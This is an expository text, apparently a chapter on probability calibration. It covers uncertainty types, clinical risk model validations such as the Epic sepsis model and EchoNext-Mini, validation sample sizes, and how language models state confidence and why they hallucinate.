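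Suppose two models differ by at least 20 points for at least 10% of patients. One of the models gives the higher prediction for at least half of these patients. In that group, which makes up at least 5% of all patients, the models' average predictions differ by at least 20 points, so at least one average is at least 10 points away from the true frequency. The hospital measures the frequency and shifts the predictions of the model that is further off. As in multicalibration, this lowers that model's squared error by at least 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The two models' squared errors total at most 2, so after at most 4,000 such corrections the models differ by 20 points or more for fewer than 10% of patients.

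For patients in the table with a positive scan and a negative blood test, the hospital would find a frequency of 50% and raise model B's prediction from 30% to 50%. For patients in the third row, it would lower model B's prediction from 50% to 30%. The two models would then differ by only 10 points for every patient, and model B would be more accurate than before.

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein conclude that people who agree on the data can't go on disagreeing substantially about individual probabilities. This is useful to someone who asks why one hospital's model gives them twice the risk that another's does. But two models can give the same probabilities and both be wrong. After the fixes, model B gives 50% to everyone with a positive scan, although 60% of them are ill, and 30% to everyone else, although only 20% of them are. If the hospital now recalibrates model B, model B becomes identical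 to model A. Both models then give 60% to the patient with the negative blood test, although the hospital has already measured a frequency of 50% among such patients. Two copies of the same model would give the same probabilities from the start, so the procedure would not correct any errors they share.

### Chance or ignorance

Suppose a calibrated model gives 1,000 patients a 50% probability of falling ill. Each patient's outcome might be like a coin toss that nothing could predict. Or half the patients might carry a gene that makes illness certain, while the others are safe. The scores and outcomes look the same in both cases, so a calibration audit can't distinguish them. Researchers call uncertainty due to chance aleatoric and uncertainty due to ignorance epistemic. Gopalan and Hu note the same limitation in squared loss, which can be high either because outcomes are random or because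 they follow a rule too complicated for the model.

A doctor deciding whether to order another test needs to know whether a probability of 50% reflects an unknown gene or pure chance. If a wrong decision has a loss of 1 either way, acting on that probability gives an average loss of 0.5. A test for the gene would reduce this to zero, but no test would help if the outcome were a coin toss. Grouping loss measures only what a better model could learn from the same inputs, so if the gene is neither among the inputs nor related to them, the grouping loss is zero even though testing for the gene would help.

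Second-order models are meant to separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. They output a distribution of probabilities for each case, for example the predictions of ten separately trained networks. If all ten give 50%, the model attributes the uncertainty to chance. If five give 10% and five give 90%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement suggests that the networks haven't learned enough about this kind of case.

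*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test called epistemic calibration for models that give a distribution of predictions for each case. Among all cases with the same distribution, the event must happen at a rate equal to the distribution's average. Ordinary calibration requires this only among all cases with the same average. Suppose that in half the cases all ten networks give 50%, and the event happens in 30% of them. In the other half, five networks give 10% and five give 90%, and the event happens in 70% of them. The average prediction is 50% in every case and the event happens in 50% of cases overall, so the averages are calibrated. The model still fails Hoarau's stricter test, because the rate is not 50% within either half.

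Hoarau also expresses the condition in terms of the spread of the predictions. Let m be their average, v their variance, and r the frequency of the event among cases with this distribution. The average squared distance between the individual predictions and r is

v + (m − r)².

Epistemic calibration requires this to equal v, the model's reported uncertainty. The two are equal exactly when m = r, however large v is. Hoarau proves that, in an epistemically calibrated model, the spread contains no information about the outcome beyond what the average provides.

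The condition therefore doesn't test whether a model's reported epistemic uncertainty is real. Suppose half of all patients are ill. One model gives every patient ten predictions of 50%, and another gives every patient five predictions of 0% and five of 100%. Both are epistemically calibrated, although the first model's reported epistemic uncertainty is zero and the second's is the maximum possible. The condition is closer to multicalibration, with groups defined by how the networks disagree, although Hoarau describes it as measuring whether epistemic uncertainty can be trusted.

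It is also difficult to measure. Ten networks with ten bins each have ten billion possible combinations of predictions, so an auditor has to group similar combinations. Hoarau proves that the estimate converges to the true error if the relevant frequencies vary smoothly and the numbers of cases, networks and bins all grow without limit, but this gives no margin of error for a finite audit.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, two methods that randomly switch off parts of a network for each prediction had low epistemic calibration error. Among the methods designed to report epistemic uncertainty, random forests (collections of decision trees) had the highest error. Bayesian logistic regression had almost no error on artificial data that fitted its assumptions, but it had the second-highest error in that group on CIFAR-10.

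Higher-order calibration, which Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues developed in 2024, is the stronger requirement that the distribution a model reports should match the actual spread of risks among the cases that receive it. Checking this requires several independent outcomes for the same case. If each of the 1,000 patients with a score of 10% could have two independent outcomes, the average probability that both would be cancer is (0.02² + 0.18²)/2 = 0.0164. If everyone's risk were exactly 10%, it would be 0.01. The difference of 0.0064 is the grouping loss.

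Each patient either has cancer or doesn't, and a hospital can't observe a second outcome for the same patient. If several radiologists label the same scan, the spread of their labels shows how much they disagree, not how much the risk of cancer varies.

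## Calibration in medicine and in language models

Medical researchers usually check a risk model by external validation, running the finished model on patients whose data were not used to develop it. This is an audit in the sense used so far, but it rarely produces an upper bound on the ECE. Most studies report how well the model ranks patients by risk, and some add summary measures of calibration.

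### How clinical studies check calibration

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide in the medical journal BMJ, recommends several such measures. The simplest is the ratio of observed to expected events. If the predicted risks add up to 80 cancers but 100 patients have cancer, the ratio is 1.25, so the model underestimates risk on average. Calibration-in-the-large expresses the same comparison as a difference. Both measures compare only averages, so a model that gives every patient the same risk gets a perfect score if that risk equals the observed rate.

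The calibration slope shows whether the predictions are too extreme. It is the best-fitting β in

logit(true frequency) = α + β × logit(predicted risk),

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). This is Platt scaling used to diagnose a model instead of repairing it. A calibrated model has a slope of 1. If α is 0 and the slope is 0.5, a prediction of 90% corresponds to a true frequency of only 75%, and a prediction of 10% to one of 25%. Slopes below 1 are typical of models that fitted their training data too closely.

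The guide also recommends a calibration curve, which plots the estimated frequency against the predicted risk, because errors over particular ranges of risk can remain even if the average is right and the slope is 1. The average distance between this curve and the diagonal estimates the ECE, though it depends on how the researchers smoothed the curve. The guide advises against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test because its result depends on an arbitrary grouping of patients and doesn't show the size or direction of the error.

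### Good ranking with wrong risks

The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. Dividing every predicted risk by ten would not change the AUROC, so a high AUROC is no evidence of calibration.

In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) tested EchoNext-Mini, a publicly released neural network that uses electrocardiograms to estimate the risk of each of 11 heart conditions and the risk of having at least one. The 45,878 patients came from a Boston hospital that had no part in training the model. Each had an echocardiogram, the ultrasound scan that settles the diagnosis, within a year of the electrocardiogram.

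| Condition | AUROC | Average predicted risk | Observed frequency | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the conditions | 0.790 | 44.4% | 47.2% | 0.93 |
| Right ventricular dysfunction | 0.837 | 35.6% | 5.8% | 1.11 |
| Aortic stenosis | 0.783 | 40.4% | 5.1% | 0.94 |
| Pericardial effusion | 0.765 | 38.8% | 0.6% | 1.36 |

The model ranked patients most accurately for right ventricular dysfunction but overestimated that risk sixfold. For aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, the calibration slope was close to 1, but the average predicted risk was 35 percentage points too high, so the ECE must be at least 35 points. The Brier score for this condition was 0.215, worse than the 0.048 that would result from giving every patient a risk of 5.1%.

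The new hospital did not cause the error, because the model also overestimated risk on its own test data, where the average predicted risk of aortic stenosis was 34.3% and the observed frequency was 5.3%. Otabor and colleagues largely corrected the error by adding the logit of each condition's frequency in the training data to the model's logit. This is the prevalence correction described earlier, applied to a model that learned from ill and healthy patients as though they were equally common. It can be made without outcome data from the new hospital. If 5% of the training patients had the condition, a raw score of 50% becomes a risk of 5%, and a raw score of 68% becomes a risk of 10%. A clinic that ordered an echocardiogram whenever the raw score exceeded 10% would probably order one for almost every patient.

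Two features of the data limit the result. Doctors had already ordered an echocardiogram for every patient, so the frequencies would be lower in a screening programme. The labels also needed correcting, because the database often had no graded entry for aortic stenosis and the usual convention counts a missing entry as healthy. Otabor and colleagues checked the underlying measurements and found 278 more cases, about an eighth of the total.

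### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Several external validations, including one that Andrew Wong and colleagues published in 2021, found that it ranked patients poorly and was poorly calibrated. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs in such studies range from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

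In 2022, Epic replaced the model with one that is built from decision trees and that each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. At each site they chose the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

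| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Scores above the threshold that preceded sepsis during the stay | 13% | 26% | 14% | 24% |

If the score were a calibrated percentage risk of sepsis during the stay, at least 37% of the scores above a threshold of 37 would precede sepsis. At Emory only 14% did, and the frequency was below the threshold at the other sites too. The two sites with the best ranking had the largest gaps. Wong and colleagues say only that the scores reflect risk, so the gaps don't prove that the model fails at what Epic designed it for. But a nurse who reads a score of 37 as a 37% chance of sepsis will usually be too worried. (The calibration plots themselves are in the study's supplement.)

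The practical drawback is false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the model locally and suppress repeated alerts. Patients without a blood count get no reliable score in their first hour, so the study excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases.

A deployed model can also change the outcomes that researchers use to check it. Under the study's definition, a patient counts as having sepsis only if clinicians order a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. If an alert instead leads to early treatment that prevents sepsis, a correct forecast will look too high. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, and the old model had already been triggering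 alerts at all four sites, so the bias may be small in this study.

### How many patients a validation needs

An old rule of thumb is to validate a clinical prediction model on at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. *External validation of clinical prediction models* reports that even 200 can be too few to estimate calibration precisely. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend calculating the required number for each model instead.

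To show the danger of small studies, Riley and colleagues simulated 100 validations of a perfectly calibrated covid-19 model, each with 100 patients. For patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated frequency of deterioration ranged from about 0 to 30%. In their worked example for this model, 43% of patients deteriorate and the AUROC is 0.77. Estimating the ratio of observed to expected events with a 95% confidence interval 0.22 wide takes 423 patients. Estimating the calibration slope with an interval 0.3 wide takes 949 patients, of whom 408 deteriorate, so they recommend at least 949.

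Now suppose the outcome is a cancer that 2% of patients have. The relative error in the observed number of cancers is about 1/√(number of cancers). To get an interval 0.22 wide for the ratio, we need about 313 cancers, or 15,600 patients. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* gives a variance formula for the slope. If the AUROC is again 0.77 and the logits have a bell-shaped distribution among both ill and healthy patients, we need about 173 cancers, or 8,700 patients, for an interval 0.3 wide. The hospital needs the larger sample of 15,600 patients, which is 16 times as many as in the covid-19 example.

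Even this number leaves considerable uncertainty for the patients at highest risk, because the slope is known only to within about 0.11. If predictions near the middle of the range are right, a predicted risk of 20% could correspond to a true frequency between 17% and 24%.

The ECE is a poor acceptance standard for such a rare outcome. A model that gives every patient a risk of 0% has an ECE of 2% and would pass the 3% threshold used earlier. The ratio of observed to expected events reveals this failure because the expected number is zero.

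### Reporting standards and approval

Riley and colleagues note that validation studies often neglect calibration, even though TRIPOD, the main reporting guideline for studies of clinical prediction models, includes it. Two reviews of neural networks and related models for electrocardiograms confirm this. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography for Prediction of Sudden Cardiac Death* found that 3 of 20 studies reported calibration. In *Artificial Intelligence–Enhanced Electrocardiography for the Diagnosis of Heart Failure*, none of the included studies had formally assessed it. Under a reporting guideline, researchers are also only expected to report the calibration error, not to keep it below a maximum.

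Regulatory approval need not depend on calibration. The Korean Ministry of Food and Drug Safety approved DeepiCARS, a partly neural model that predicts cardiac arrest in intensive care within 12 hours. Gim, Lim and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the model's maker, describe the confirmatory trial in *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours*. The trial's main criterion was that the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC stay above 0.80. The investigators added a calibration plot only after the protocol was approved.

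The trial could not have checked absolute risks directly, because half of its 214 patients had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2% to 3% of intensive care patients in general. The score is also calculated as if arrests and non-arrests were equally common. The trial's alarm threshold was 66. If 1% of the model's predictions are made in the 12 hours before an arrest, a calibrated score of 66 on this scale means a risk of about 1.9%. Gim and colleagues converted the output to absolute risk for their later tests at another hospital.

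Some researchers think that calibration matters less when a clinic acts on patients' ranks. Rothwell, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, compared four neural networks on 112,621 British mammograms that radiologists had judged normal. They counted how many later cancers were in each network's top 4% of scores, since a screening programme can recall only a limited number of women. The best network's top 4% included 241 of the 1,225 later cancers. About 5.3% of the women in that group later had cancer, compared with 1.1% overall.

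Ranks are enough to fill a clinic's fixed number of appointments, but they don't show whether an extra scan is worthwhile or what to tell a woman about her risk. For that, the clinic needs to know how often cancer occurs in the top group, and estimating this amounts to histogram binning with one bin of interest. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes a hospital that did something similar with Mirai, a risk model whose scores aren't on a probability scale. The hospital used 114,229 of its own past mammograms to set the threshold at the top tenth, where it expected about 60 cancers per 1,000 examinations. If the population changes, the cancer rate in the top tenth may change too.

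### What a language model's probability refers to

In all these studies the event was clear, even if the labels were imperfect, but for language models somebody first has to define it. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. These probabilities apply to wordings, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose a user asks for the maximum daily dose of a drug, and the model would write "4 g" 50% of the time, "4,000 mg" 30% of the time and "3 g" the other 20%. The most likely wording has a probability of 50%, but the two wordings that mean 4 grams have a combined probability of 80%. Neither number has to match how often such answers are correct.

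On a multiple-choice question, one can measure a model's confidence by the probabilities it gives the letters A to D, which avoids the problem that the same answer can be worded in many ways. For other questions, one can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works for any model, including those whose makers don't reveal token probabilities, but the number may depend on how the request is phrased. One can also ask the same question ten times and use the share of answers that agree. This takes ten times as much computation and requires a rule for when two answers are the same. It also fails if the model has learned something false and gives the same wrong answer every time.

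OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and clearly less calibrated afterwards. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarises a later explanation, that training a model to give its example texts the highest possible probability tends to produce calibrated confidence, while training it to maximise a reward produces overconfidence.

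Suppose answer A is correct with probability 60% and answer B with probability 40%. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. If the model instead gets one point for each correct answer, choosing A 60% of the time scores 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 points on average, while always choosing A scores 0.6. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model's probability for A towards 100%, although A is still correct with probability 60%. The model could still state a confidence of 60% in words.

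### Measurements of stated confidence

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average the models stated a confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions, such as logic puzzles from a law school admission test, and mostly underconfident on easy science and reading questions. Psychologists call the same pattern in people the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder.

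One of the six sets, LifeEval, controls the difficulty directly. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model predicts the age at death and gives a probability that the prediction is right to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables give the true probability for every prediction, so the outcomes add no sampling noise. When the prediction had to be right to within a year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. Models that reason at length before answering had an average binned error of 3.7% on the whole set, compared with 15.0% for the others. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an error of 2.5%.

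*ConfidenceBench* used 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including 50 that nobody could answer without having seen a particular object or event. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% each time. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Brier scores depend on accuracy as well as calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so it could have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% for every question.

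In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It stated a probability for each and then attempted the 87 that passed an audit. The AUROC of its confidence was 0.714, so its confidence partly predicted which problems it would solve. With only 87 problems, the margin of error is at least 0.1. As with the heart conditions, the AUROC doesn't show whether the model solves 70% of the problems to which it assigns a 70% probability. If the model was miscalibrated, its choice of problems wouldn't explain why, because a calibrated forecaster stays calibrated on cases selected by its own forecasts.

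In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, six models judged an author's age from the text. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was correct or higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed greatly between models, so it was mostly a sign of which model was answering. In such a case, recalibration could correct the average, but no increasing map from old confidence to new could make confidence informative about correctness.

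### Recalibrating "this answer is correct"

The guarantees for yes-or-no outcomes carry over if the event is "the grader marks this answer as correct" and the questions are independent draws from a fixed stream. The score can be any of the three kinds of confidence. With 5,000 graded answers and histogram binning with five bins, every output is within about 4.8 percentage points of the true frequency, with 90% confidence. Stated confidence has the advantage that the same few values recur, so an auditor doesn't have to assume a smooth calibration curve. On LifeEval, five of the six models that don't reason at length gave rounded numbers at least 99% of the time.

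A new mix of questions can invalidate the guarantee, just as a new mix of patients can. If answers given with 80% confidence are correct for 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, accuracy falls from 80% to 70% when hard questions go from a quarter of these answers to half. The hard-easy effect makes this kind of error likely, and users may cause it by bringing harder problems to a model that has worked well for them. Questions from one user about the same document also aren't independent, so 5,000 answers may contain much less information than the formula assumes.

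Errors by the grader can be worse than random noise. Developers often use a second language model as the grader, and it may make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the first model assigns 95% confidence to a group of answers, but only 80% are correct. If the grader accepts all the correct answers and three quarters of the wrong ones, it marks 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 95% as correct, and the model appears perfectly calibrated. Grading more answers this way would make the auditor more confident in this false result.

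Calibration for single claims doesn't determine how reliable a long answer is. If a summary of a patient's record contains 20 claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, we expect one false claim. The chance that the whole summary is true is 36% if the errors are independent, but it could be as high as 95% if the errors always occur together, or as low as zero if each summary contains exactly one error. "80% confident" therefore means little for a long answer until somebody specifies whether it refers to the chance that all the claims are true or the chance that a typical one is.

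### Filtering claims with conformal prediction

Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed in 2024 to handle long answers by deleting doubtful claims. Their method applies split conformal prediction to whole answers. With 999 held-out answers and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Split each held-out answer into claims, give every claim a positive confidence score, and have people mark the false ones.
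2. For each answer, record the highest score of any false claim, or 0 if every claim is true.
3. Take the 900th smallest of these 999 numbers as the cut-off.
4. Delete every claim in a new answer whose score is at or below the cut-off.

If the new answer is exchangeable with the held-out ones, then with probability at least 90% its highest-scoring false claim is at or below the cut-off, and the method deletes all its false claims. An empty answer always satisfies this guarantee. The guarantee holds even if the scores are bad, but the answers may then become very short. For example, if more than a tenth of the held-out answers contain a false claim with a score above 0.95, the cut-off is also above 0.95, and the method removes most of what the model wrote.

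As with other conformal methods, the 90% is an average, so answers about rare diseases may contain errors much more often. The guarantee also does not cover omissions. Suppose an answer correctly recommends a painkiller and warns against combining it with a blood thinner. If the warning has a low score, the method may delete it and leave only the recommendation, which is true but dangerous for some patients. If the people who mark the held-out claims miss errors, the guarantee covers only the errors they would have noticed.

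### Does calibration cause false statements?

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model with good predictive performance will state falsehoods even if its training data contain none. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts that one can't infer from others, such as birthdays.

Suppose a model is trained on 10,000 notices that each state one person's birthday, and 2,000 of these facts appear in only one notice. If we set aside a random notice, the chance that its fact appears nowhere else is 20%. A new notice therefore has about a 20% chance of stating a fact that isn't in the training data. A model that imitates the notices accurately must state unseen facts in about 20% of its output. But the training data don't indicate which of the 365 dates is right for an unseen person, so almost all of this output is false.

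The theorem counts a model as calibrated if each group of statements that the model generates with equal probability makes up the same share of its output as of real text. A model that only repeated facts from its training data would never state a falsehood in this example, but it would give no probability to facts that make up 20% of new notices. *Innovation* (2026) restates the result as saying that a calibrated model's rate of false statements is roughly the share of unseen facts. This approximation is close when false statements greatly outnumber true ones among the unseen possibilities. *Innovation* adds further lower bounds and doesn't dispute the original ones.

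*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and other coauthors, extends the argument to errors in general, including those of models that reason or search for information. It relates writing true statements to the task of recognising them. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) summarises the new bound, under which the rate of false statements is at least twice the error rate in recognising valid ones, minus terms that depend on calibration. The experiments in this second paper focus again on facts that appear only once, because researchers can control how often a fact occurs in the training data. They examine how rare facts, miscalibration and false statements are related qualitatively, but do not strictly check the inequality.

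The kind of calibration in the 2023 paper's title differs from the kind a doctor needs. A model can be calibrated about whether its answers are correct and still decline to answer. Asked for a birthday that wasn't in its training data, it could give every date a probability of 1/365 or answer "I don't know", and neither response would be false. But such a model no longer imitates the notices, which always state a date, so it is miscalibrated in the theorem's sense. The theorem therefore applies most directly to models before post-training, and it doesn't show that an assistant with calibrated confidence has to make things up.

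*Why Language Models Hallucinate* accepts that models can abstain and argues that common tests discourage them from doing so. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing never lowers the score. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, a model that is right with probability p gains p − 3(1 − p) points on average by answering, which is positive only when p exceeds 75%. To answer only in those cases, the model needs a calibrated estimate of the probability that its answer is correct.
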